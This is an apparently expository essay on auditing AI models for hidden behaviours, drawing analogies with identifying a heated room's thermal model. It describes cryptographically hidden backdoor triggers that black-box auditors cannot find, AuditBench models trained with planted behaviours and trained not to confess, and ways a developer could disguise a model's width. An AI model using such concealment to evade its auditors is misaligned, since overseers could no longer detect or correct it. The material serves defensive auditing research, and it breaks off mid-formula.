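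Suppose a behaviour appears on a fraction ε of test inputs. The chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). To see the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − η, it is therefore enough to run

m = ln(1/η)/ε

tests. For ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.05, this is about 29,960. For a behaviour that appears on one input in 1,000, it is 2,996.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes the behaviour whenever it appears. An auditor who notices only half of its appearances needs twice as many tests. If none of the 29,960 tests shows the behaviour, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that it appears on fewer than about one in 10,000 inputs from the tested distribution. Customers may send inputs from a different distribution, where the behaviour could be more common.

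Choosing better inputs can save an auditor far more tests than a larger budget could add. Suppose the assistant favours Arden only when a request mentions a particular port. Most of the difficulty lies in thinking of the port, because an auditor who suspects it and names it in half of the prompts needs only five tests to reveal the behaviour.

### Lower bounds on testing from outside

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026) examines how accurately an auditor can estimate a model's average harm in real use when the inputs that trigger the harm are rare in tests. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs. These make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of inputs in real use. L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between trigger inputs and all others.

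A passive auditor draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, any method of estimation then has an expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no test hits a trigger, and the two models' outputs are then identical. Suppose ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.1 and L is 1. After 1,000 tests the error is still at least 0.023, when the true average harm could be either 0 or 0.1. After 30,000 tests this lower bound falls to about 0.001.

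An adaptive auditor chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that every new input has the same probability ε of being a trigger however cleverly the auditor chooses it. The halving strategy that located the price threshold would not work here, because the triggers form no pattern. The expected error in the worst case is at least

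(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same figures, this is about 0.00002, roughly a thousand times smaller than the passive bound. Triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests, so little harm can go unnoticed. The result shows that adaptive testing cannot find such triggers efficiently, but not that a large danger could escape an adaptive auditor.

Srivastava uses cryptography to produce the larger danger. An input is a trigger if two numbers in it match under a secret function. Someone with the key can make every input in real use a trigger, while an auditor without it has a negligible chance of finding one. The result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions and requires that the auditor cannot compute the secret function. An auditor with the weights might be able to find the function inside the network and run it to construct a trigger.

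These are all worst-case results, and Srivastava notes they do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. But they do rule out a general guarantee of safety based on a modest number of tests of outputs alone.

### What internal access changes

Srivastava also considers an auditor with internal access who has a probe that reads from activations whether a trigger is present. Its quality, γ, is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of triggers that it flags, and specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves unflagged. According to the paper, the auditor can estimate average harm to within r, with probability 1 − η, from

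18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²)

samples each from tests and from real use. For γ = 0.8, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is about 61,700. The number does not depend on how rare triggers are in tests.

Besides the probe, this auditor has inputs from real use, which the auditors without internal access do not receive. If they did, they could run the model on those inputs and average the harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, 738 samples would then be enough for the same accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the real inputs. A probe could still help if harm takes a lot of work to judge or does not show in the output.

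The paper's correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. Suppose the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, one real input in ten is a trigger, and harm is 1 on triggers and 0 otherwise. The average harm is 0.1, but the published formulas give 0.012 even with unlimited data from real use, because they leave out how often the probe flags an input. The sample size above is therefore not a valid guarantee for the published method. The bounds for auditors without internal access do not depend on this correction.

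Even with a correct formula, an auditor would struggle to obtain the probe, because measuring its sensitivity requires known examples of triggers. If one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, collecting 100 examples would take about a million inputs, and the auditor would have to recognize the triggers without the probe. An auditor who already had those examples would know much of what the audit was meant to discover. A test model with a planted behaviour could supply examples, but the probe's error rates might differ on the audited model.

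Small errors in a probe's assumed sensitivity or specificity matter when triggers are rare. Suppose an auditor believes that a probe has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, but the true specificity is 98 per cent. On a model with no triggers, the probe flags 2 per cent of inputs, and the auditor, correcting for the assumed rates, estimates that 1.1 per cent of inputs are triggers. Even if the specificity really is 99 per cent, only about one flagged input in 112 is a trigger when triggers make up one input in 10,000. Such a probe is more useful for choosing which inputs to examine than for certifying that a model is safe.

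### AuditBench

The theory covers worst cases, while *AuditBench* measures how often an automated auditor finds planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

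The team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that did not confess or by using a stricter method, KTO, that also penalized answers that did. Each combination of behaviour, planting method and hiding method produced one model, for a total of 56.

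The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the ten to be right. The team ran each configuration 16 times on every model, which made 896 runs per configuration.

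| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

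In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With generated prompts, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results to the auditor.

The five tools that use activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same training. With the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

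The training method mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent on document-trained models with the milder training, but 22.2 per cent on conversation-trained models with the stricter training. In that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who had tried a tool only on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the others.

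### From useful evidence to a correct answer

Some tools produced good evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They tested each tool's output separately from the full audit in two ways. They asked a model to guess the behaviour from that output alone, and they checked whether single outputs pointed clearly to the right answer. They then looked for reasons why good evidence did not always lead to a successful audit.

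The auditor never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. Petri turns short instructions into test conversations, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Auditors that read its reports questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with some behaviours. Auditors with its reports found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found an animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering the model towards honesty hurt the results more, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

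Auditors also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on programming tests, and a tool that reads activations found features in it related to the format of programming problems. The auditor responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

In other cases an activation tool led the auditor to a better question. Chat alone revealed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs on a document-trained model. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features raised this to eight, because the auditor saw features about regulation and asked about the topic. But text completion with generated prompts revealed the bias in 15.

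### How much of the gain comes from varied inputs

The large gains from generated prompts may not come only from better excitation, because variety was not the only difference. The second model also did work that the auditor often neglected. Text returned by tools did not count towards the 25,000-token limit, so auditors with generated prompts could see many more of the model's answers. A fairer test of variety, which *AuditBench* does not include, would compare 100 different prompts with 100 samples from a few prompts, with the same model running both sets.

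Text completion with generated prompts worked much better on models trained on documents than on those trained on conversations. It succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6 per cent on those with the stricter training. The overall rate was 58.0 per cent and all four groups contain 14 models, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the conversation-trained models. The document-trained models had learned from texts that described their behaviour, and text completion lets a model produce similar texts. In many of the runs on document-trained models, the prompts may therefore have recovered the training material rather than triggered the behaviour.

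Recovered training material can still lead an auditor to the right test. When the model that favours Anthropic researchers had to write user messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages revealed the condition that triggers the behaviour, which random testing is slow to find. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder training. None of the activation tools helped with this behaviour.

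It is unclear how well these results apply to behaviours that nobody planted. The researchers note that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more gradually in training, and that the main results come from a single base model. They also say that how a tool is set up for the auditing agent matters as much as the technique behind it, though this may become less true as agents become more capable. Every audited model had a planted behaviour, and the auditor had ten guesses, so the success rates do not measure how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

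## Fitting the unknown part when the rest is known

After a well-designed experiment, the engineer has a record of heater powers, outdoor temperatures and air temperatures, and two energy balances that contain four unknown numbers. The engineer usually finds these numbers by using the equations to predict each reading from the earlier ones, and adjusting the numbers until the predictions are as accurate as possible.

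### Predicting one step ahead

The procedure has five steps:

1. The engineer keeps the energy balances fixed and guesses Ci, Cw, a, b and the starting temperatures.
2. The model predicts the next air temperature from the readings so far.
3. The engineer subtracts this prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, ε.
4. An algorithm uses the residual to correct the running estimate of the air and wall temperatures, then returns to step 2 for the next reading.
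5. At the end of the record, an optimizer adds up the cost of all the residuals, changes the guesses in a direction that lowers it, and runs through the record again. It stops when no small change lowers the cost further.

Kristensen, Madsen and Jørgensen (2004), in *Parameter estimation in stochastic grey-box models*, describe a widely used version of this fit, which also copes with irregular sampling, missing readings and occasional outliers. For a single sensor, its cost function is, apart from a constant,

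J(θ) = ½ Σ_t [ε_t²/R_t + ln R_t]

where R_t is the variance that the model expects the residual to have. The first term penalizes residuals that are large compared with what the model expects. The second prevents the optimizer from excusing every error by making R_t enormous. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the parameters that minimize J are also those that make the recorded data most likely.

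In the cold-wall case, the air is at 18 °C, the wall at 10 °C and the heater at 3 kilowatts. The model predicts an air temperature five minutes later of 17.58 °C with a = 1 and 17.92 °C with a = 0.5. If the thermometer then reads 17.6 °C and the expected standard deviation is 0.1 °C, the first term for this reading is 0.01 with a = 1 and 5.0 with a = 0.5. This one reading already counts heavily against the lower value.

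The engineer can also use earlier estimates of the parameters by adding a penalty for deviating from them. If a builder's specification gives b as 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05, the penalty is ½(b − 0.2)²/0.05². This helps when the data barely constrain b, as in the one-hour experiment, but the fitted value then comes almost entirely from the specification.

### Why the fit needs two kinds of noise

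R_t combines the two noise terms of the state-space form. Process noise changes the room, as when someone opens a window, while measurement noise, such as a thermometer error, changes only the reading. If a draught suddenly cools the air by 1 °C, three hours later the air is still about a quarter of a degree colder than it would have been, because the wall has lost heat too.

If the engineer leaves out process noise and simulates the whole record from the starting temperatures, the simulated air is too warm for hundreds of readings in a row after the draught, and the optimizer changes the parameters to reduce those errors. A fit that includes process noise has a large residual when the draught occurs, but its later predictions start from the corrected temperatures. If the engineer leaves out measurement noise instead, the algorithm treats every thermometer error as a real change in the room.

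Kristensen (2002), in *Fed-Batch Process Modelling for State Estimation and Optimal Control*, measured this effect on a simulated fermenter, a tank where microbes grow on a sugar-like substrate that flows in gradually. Without process noise, one-step prediction and whole-run simulation recovered the true parameters about equally well. The results below are for one batch with strong process noise.

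| Quantity | True value | One-step prediction | Whole-run simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Starting substrate | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Starting volume | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.61 |

In a second batch with equally strong noise, the growth rates were 0.97 and 0.88, so the size of the bias varies between experiments. One-step fitting favours models that predict the next reading well. If the model has to predict far ahead and process noise is negligible, Kristensen recommends a final fit by whole-run simulation.

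Estimating the process noise separately for each equation can also show which equation is wrong. Kristensen, Madsen and Jørgensen (2003), in *Stochastic Grey-Box Modelling*, fitted the same kind of fermenter with a model that wrongly assumed a constant growth rate. The estimated noise was significant in the two equations that contain the growth rate, those for microbes and substrate, but not in the equation for volume.

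The researchers then added the growth rate to the state as a fourth quantity that could vary over time, after which only its equation had significant process noise. A plot of the estimated growth rate showed that it depended on the amount of substrate but not on the amount of microbes. They recognized the curve as a standard growth law, put that law into the model and found no significant process noise left. The example was favourable because the data came from a simulation that used exactly this law and the sensors measured all three original quantities. Kristensen's thesis acknowledges that nobody has proved the procedure finds the true model in general.

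### Deciding how much structure to include

A room has more parts than air and wall, and each part that the engineer adds will improve the fit at least slightly. Bacher and Madsen used likelihood-ratio tests to decide when to stop adding parts to their model of the Danish test building. The log-likelihood, l, is −J apart from a constant, so higher values mean a better fit. When a larger model contains a smaller one as a special case, the test statistic is

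2(l_larger − l_smaller)

If the extra part has no effect, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. With one extra parameter, it exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

Bacher and Madsen modelled a 120-square-metre wooden building with electric heaters, using the six days of readings described earlier. They began with a model that had a single temperature for the whole building. In each round they fitted several small extensions, kept the one with the best fit, and checked that its residuals and parameter values made sense. They fitted 17 models in all.

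| Round | Part added | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One temperature for everything | 6 | 2,482.6 | – |
| 1 | Heaters | 10 | 3,911.1 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 2 | Outer walls and roof | 14 | 5,517.1 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 3 | The temperature sensor itself | 18 | 5,612.4 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 4 | Sunlight on the outer walls and roof | 19 | 5,614.6 | 0.011 |
| 5 | A direct path from indoor air to outdoors | 20 | 5,614.7 | 0.68 |

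They stopped at round 5 and kept the model from round 4. The published test statistics are all about 1.44 times the values given by the published log-likelihoods, as if calculated with base-2 instead of natural logarithms. After correction, the p-value in round 4 is about 0.04, which is still below the 5 per cent limit. The choice of model therefore does not change, but the evidence for the last addition is weaker than it looks.

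Stopping at the single-temperature model would have given wrong values for some of the building's properties. Its estimate of the slowest time constant was 10.9 hours, compared with 19.3 in the final model, and its estimate of total heat capacity was less than half the final figure of 4.36 kilowatt-hours per degree.

The test is also better evidence that a model needs another part than of what that part is. In round 2, adding interior walls and furniture instead of the outer walls and roof raised the log-likelihood to 5,513.1, almost as high as the chosen model's. The model clearly needed another store of heat, but either choice gave most of the improvement. An auditor who adds a component called "preference for Arden" to a model of the purchasing assistant should likewise be careful about the name.

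### Adding a learned correction

Sometimes the engineer knows that something is missing but has no equation for it. Donati, Mammarella and colleagues (2025), in *Combining off-white and sparse black models in multi-step physics-based systems identification*, keep the physical equations and add a flexible correction:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), θ) + Σ_i ω_i φ_i(x(t), u(t))

The functions φ_i come from a list that the engineer chooses, such as polynomials and sigmoids, and the fit determines their coefficients ω_i together with the physical parameters θ.

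The main danger is that the correction takes over effects that belong to the physics. Suppose the list for the room includes the difference between wall and air temperature. The first energy balance becomes

Ci dTi/dt = a(Tw − Ti) + c(Tw − Ti) + Φ

where c is the coefficient of the correction. Even if the other equation still contained a separate coefficient for the wall's side of the exchange, the air's equation would determine only the sum a + c. The predictions could be perfect with a = 0.3 and c = 0.7, but the engineer would report less than a third of the true heat transfer.

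To prevent this, Donati and colleagues add a penalty γ Σ|ω_i| to the squared prediction errors. The optimizer then sets a coefficient to zero unless its function reduces the errors by more than the coefficient adds to the penalty. In the room example, it would choose c = 0 and a = 1. However, the penalty favors physical explanations even when they are wrong. If a fan near the wall actually added 0.7 to the heat transfer, the fit would still attribute all of it to a.

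They tested the method on a laboratory benchmark in which a pump fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one. The physical equations have four parameters and ignore overflow. Adding the correction reduced the typical error on new data from 0.67 to 0.26 volts (the sensor measures water level in volts), while eight earlier methods had errors between 0.34 and 0.48 volts. The correction improved predictions, but nobody has published the tanks' true parameters, so the test can't show whether it distorted the physical part of the model.

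A simulated vehicle provides better evidence on that point because its true parameters were known. The worst-case error in the physical parameters averaged 1.19 when the fit picked the right correction terms and 1.79 when it was not guaranteed to do so. However, the 12 candidate functions included the exact three missing terms, which an engineer could not count on with a real vehicle.

### The base model as the known part

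An auditor can treat a fine-tuned language model in the same way if its base model is available. The base is the known part, and the effect of fine-tuning is the unknown correction. For a token v after a text x,

logit_tuned(v, x) = logit_base(v, x) + Δ(v, x)

The auditor has an advantage over Donati and colleagues because the base has no unknown parameters. The correction therefore has none to distort, and the auditor can calculate Δ by subtraction without fitting anything.

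But Δ contains everything the training changed, including tone, formatting, accidental side effects and any hidden preference. It also contains any error about which model the training started from. If the purchasing assistant came from a newer release of the base model than the firm stated, the auditor would attribute the changes between releases to the firm's fine-tuning.

The other difficulty is that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 differences at every position in every text. The auditor has to reduce these to something a person can read.

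### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this by counting. It runs both models on the same ordinary web text, by default the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 documents. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. Averaging the logit differences instead mostly gave noise.

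The method relies on fine-tuning affecting a model's outputs even in contexts unrelated to its subject. One test model, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had learned false facts about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. A rise of 2.94 multiplies the odds of "cake" relative to any token with an unchanged logit by about 19.

Kocher and colleagues compared their method with Activation Difference Lens, which looks for such traces in the average difference between the two models' activations. They trained versions of the cake model on the false documents alone and on mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text, which makes the trace fainter. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture. An AI agent given Diff Mining's token list also described the training more accurately than one given the other method's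 results. In this comparison, output scores were more useful than activations, although all the models were small and had learned about the same subject.

The largest test used Llama 3.3 70B, which had been trained to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models and then to conceal this. Reward models are the systems that score answers during training. The token list pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI" was among the 100 most raised tokens at 59 per cent of positions, and "Kotlin", the programming language that one of the biases concerned, at 15 per cent. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be among them at 0.1 per cent of positions.

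A token is only a clue to a behaviour. From the token "Kotlin" alone, an auditor cannot infer that the model believes reward models penalise a particular feature of the language. The token list also included the common words "for", "in" and "to". The researchers could match tokens to biases because they had the full list of biases.

The choice of text also affected the results. Tokens for colours appeared when the researchers used multilingual text, which pointed to a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. The token "odds" appeared when they used mathematics problems, which pointed to a bias about how to write probabilities. This is a milder form of the excitation problem, because the text has to relate to the behaviour but need not trigger it.

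A second version of the method groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. It approximates the table of positive differences by the product of two smaller tables, one giving each topic's strength in each context and the other giving each topic's tokens. On a model trained on both cake baking and Python comments, the researchers set the number of topics to five. One topic was clearly baking, another was mostly programming, and a third consisted of fragments in capital letters, probably from headings in the training documents. The user has to choose the number of topics without a counterpart to the likelihood-ratio test that Bacher and Madsen used to decide when to stop. An auditor could at least check whether the topics found in one set of texts also describe the differences in another.

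For the purchasing assistant, the auditor would run both the firm's model and the public base on web text and on a set of purchasing requests. If "Arden" ranked high, the reason might only be that the training documents contained many Arden invoices. The auditor would then measure the preference directly by comparing the two models' averages of the score D from the worked list.

### When subtraction stops working

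The subtraction requires the base model, but a developer that trains its own models may keep every earlier version private. Another company's model is a poor substitute, because the difference would then reflect both models' entire training histories. The two models also need the same tokenizer. Kocher and colleagues suggest that aligning tokens might remove this requirement, but they did not test this.

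Problems caused by extensive training are harder to recognize, because the subtraction still produces a list. Kocher and colleagues expect fine-tuning mostly to adjust existing behaviour, since it usually takes far less computation than the original training. When they examined a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These tokens correctly reflect the most widespread change, but a style change this large could push a narrow preference off the list. Mixing ordinary text into the cake model's training had a similar side effect, often raising pornographic and vulgar tokens unrelated to the false facts.

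An appendix to *Diff Mining* discusses further problems caused by restricted access to scores. A full list of log-probabilities works as well as logits, because the two differ only by a constant at each position, which does not change the ranking of the differences. Subtracting plain probabilities would work less well, because it would favour tokens that were already likely.

A service that returns only the top five tokens may leave out every token that matters to the audit. Suppose "cake" has a probability of one in a million after a sentence about tennis. If fine-tuning makes it 19 times as likely, it is still far below the top five. An auditor who could only sample text would need about 160,000 samples at that position for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The appendix suggests filling in the missing scores or sampling the same prompt many times, but reports no experiment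 with either.

### What the architecture can and cannot supply

Auditors without a base model may still know the architecture, but this constrains a network's behaviour much less than physics constrains a room's temperature. Both the architecture and the room's energy balances determine how the parts connect and leave numbers to be fitted to data. The energy balances leave only four, each with a physical meaning and a plausible range, and more heating makes the room warmer whatever their values. The architecture of a large language model leaves billions of numbers, and almost any behaviour is possible until training has set them.

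The 56 test models in *AuditBench*, for example, share one architecture but have 14 different hidden behaviours. An auditor who knew only the architecture would have no reason to expect one behaviour over another. An architecture is closer to a black-box model with a fixed number of internal quantities than to a set of physical laws.

Knowing an AI model's architecture also helps less than knowing a room's physics when predicting behaviour under untested conditions. An engineer who has fitted a model of the room to data taken at 0 °C outside can predict the room's behaviour at −10 °C, because energy balances hold at both temperatures. No comparable law connects an AI model's answers about office chairs to its answers about medicines.

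The architecture imposes some exact limits that an auditor can use. In a standard language model, the activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens. If a request names Arden first and Belmont second, the activations at "Arden" cannot contain a comparison with the Belmont in that request, so an auditor looking for that comparison has to read the activations at "Belmont" or later.

Knowing how the firm trained the model can narrow the unknown part much more. In low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning, the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns and a rank of 16, this reduces the number of unknowns from about 67 million to 262,144. The auditor would know only the form of the change, and would still need data to find out whether it made the assistant prefer Arden.

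## Recovering a compact model from output scores

The fits in the previous section started from a known structure, either the energy balances or a base model. An engineer with neither can still build a small state-space model from a system's responses, and find out in the process how many hidden quantities the model needs. Ho and Kalman published this method in 1966, and engineers now call the methods developed from it subspace identification. Parts of this approach also work on a language model whose developer supplies full logits.

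### A table of pasts and futures

Suppose an engineer gives a linear system one unit of input for a single time step, then measures outputs of 2, 0.7, 0.29, 0.133 and 0.0641 over the next five steps. The engineer arranges these responses in a table, with a column for each past input time and a row for each future output time.

| | Input one step ago | Input two steps ago | Input three steps ago |
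|---|---|---|---|
| Output now | 2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Output one step from now | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.133 |
| Output two steps from now | 0.29 | 0.133 | 0.0641 |

Past inputs can affect future outputs only through the present state. If the state has n numbers, every column of the table is a combination of the same n patterns, so the table's rank is at most n. The entry in row i and column j is CAⁱ⁺ʲ⁻²B, where B gives the effect of an input on the state, A advances the state by one step, and C converts the state into the output. According to *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020), the rank equals n if the table has at least n rows and n columns, the system is observable, and the inputs can influence the whole state.

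The top-left two-by-two block of the table has determinant 2 × 0.29 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.09, which is not zero, so its rank is 2. In the full table, the third row is 0.7 times the second row minus 0.1 times the first, so the rank is still 2. The system therefore has two hidden states, unless another one affects only later responses, which a larger table would reveal.

Each response, like each row, is 0.7 times the previous one minus 0.1 times the one before that. A term that shrinks by a constant factor z at every step obeys this rule if z² = 0.7z − 0.1, which gives z = 0.5 or z = 0.2. Engineers call these factors the system's modes. For the heated room, the air's hourly response to the heater would give modes of about 0.95 and 0.26, which correspond to the time constants of 20 hours and 44 minutes, respectively.

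To recover the model, the engineer takes the two-by-two table H and the table H′ that starts one step later, with rows (0.7, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.133). Then A = H′H⁻¹, which has rows (0, 1) and (−0.1, 0.7). B is the first column of H, (2, 0.7), and C is (1, 0). This model reproduces all five responses and predicts that the sixth will be 0.03157.

### States without labels

Another engineer could explain the same responses with a matrix A that has 0.5 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and with B and C both equal to (1, 1). The two state variables in this model are the current sizes of the two modes, whereas in the first model they are the present output and the next one. For any invertible matrix P, replacing A with P⁻¹AP, B with P⁻¹B and C with CP leaves every response unchanged, so the method finds the states only up to a change of coordinates. Every version has the same number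 of states and the same modes. For the room, the engineer would still need the energy balances to calculate the wall temperature from the recovered states.

Almost any measurement error gives the table full rank, so engineers judge the rank from its singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes. For the three-by-three table, these are about 2.30, 0.059 and 0. If an error changed the last response to 0.065, the third value would rise to only about 0.0006, which the engineer could safely ignore.

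A larger error could hide a real state. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) states that the error in the responses should be smaller than the smallest singular value of the true table, which is 0.04 for the two-by-two table. If the third response came out as 0.245 instead of 0.29, that table would have rank 1, and the engineer would find a single mode of 0.35.

*Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (2025) first estimates the table by least squares from ordinary records of inputs and outputs, so the engineer doesn't have to apply a pulse.

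### The last layer of a language model

A language model has a similar bottleneck just before its output. Its last layer multiplies a vector g of h numbers, where h is the model's width, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are z = Wg. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from 2023, W turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits, so every possible list of logits is a linear combination of W's 4,096 columns.

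Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to measure the width of models from outside. They sent a model more than h random prompts and stacked the resulting logit vectors into a matrix. Its rank cannot exceed h, so after enough prompts each new vector is a linear combination of earlier ones. Rounding keeps the singular values after the first h from being exactly zero, so they estimated h by finding the largest relative drop between consecutive singular values. The table shows their results for six open models.

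| Model | Nominal width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

The researchers traced the unexpected figure for GPT-2 Small to the model itself rather than to a mistake. They recorded its final activations on 10,000 prompts and found only 757 distinct directions at ordinary precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, though about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be fewer than its design provides.

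The same calculation recovers the last layer as WG, where W is the true weight matrix and G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. To check the result, the researchers chose the G that best aligned it with W. The typical remaining error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized layer. They also proved that no method can recover W exactly from the logits of a standard transformer, because the activations can be rotated throughout the network and the weights adjusted without changing any logit. W is also only a small part of the model: in LLaMA 7B it has 131 million weights, about 2 per cent of the total.

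With OpenAI's permission, the researchers also tested five of its commercial models in early 2024, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found were correct. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. An auditor who wants to use these methods on a closed model should therefore ask the developer for full logits. A complete list of log-probabilities also works if the auditor first subtracts the list's average from each entry.

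### Checking a declared width and comparing versions

The most direct use is to check what a developer has declared. If a firm says its model has a width of 8,192 but the logits have rank 4,096, the firm may be serving a smaller model. The auditor can also check the declared type of normalization. LayerNorm, a common type, centres each vector, which removes one dimension. When Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average logit vector from each logit vector, the rank fell by one for models with LayerNorm but not for those with the alternative, RMSNorm.

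A matching width is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because many different models have the same width. A developer could also inflate the measured width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding small random components to its last layer, with little effect on its predictions.

Comparing two versions of a model is more informative. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) treat the space of logit vectors that a model can produce as the model's signature. They took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m and tried to write it as a combination of outputs from that checkpoint or from others. Only outputs from the same checkpoint fitted, and outputs from even the checkpoints just before and after it did not. They suggest that an auditor who repeats the same prompts later interpret the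 results as follows.

| Logits | Space of possible logits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | Low-rank adaptation of the last layer |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

The first row holds only for the prompts the auditor repeated. The third row is a proposal that the researchers did not test, and they left an efficient method to future work. One simple method may be to pool logits from before and after an update and compute the rank of the pooled table. For a model with a width of 8,192, the rank is 8,192 if the last layer is the same, 8,208 if it received an update of rank 16, and up to 16,384 if the developer retrained it fully. Coarse rounding could hide a small update, so the auditor should ask for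 the logits at high precision.

This helps with a weak item on the list for the purchasing assistant, where the auditor had only the firm's word about the base model. The base model's last layer is public. If the assistant's logits are combinations of that layer's columns to within rounding, the assistant almost certainly uses that layer, because two unrelated models are very unlikely to share the same space of logits. A match would not be direct evidence about the other layers. A mismatch would be inconclusive, since fine-tuning may have changed the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could fine-tune a model slightly to avoid recognition.

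The 2025 paper by the same team describes a signature that is harder to fake. Normalization gives the final activations a fixed length, so they lie on a sphere, and the last layer stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipsoid. In tests with four open models and one earlier checkpoint, the model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. An outsider would need about 8.4 million outputs to fit the ellipsoid of a model with a width of 4,096, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose that developers give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could check whether a disputed output came from the model. This check would establish where an output came from, but an auditor would still have to judge the behaviour.

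### From the next token to longer futures

The rank of ordinary logit vectors concerns only the next token, whereas Ho and Kalman's table connects the past to the whole future. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a table of the second kind. Each row is a history h, which is some opening text. Each column combines a future f, which is a possible continuation, with a token z. The entry is

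L(h, (f, z)) = log P(z | h, f) − the average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′

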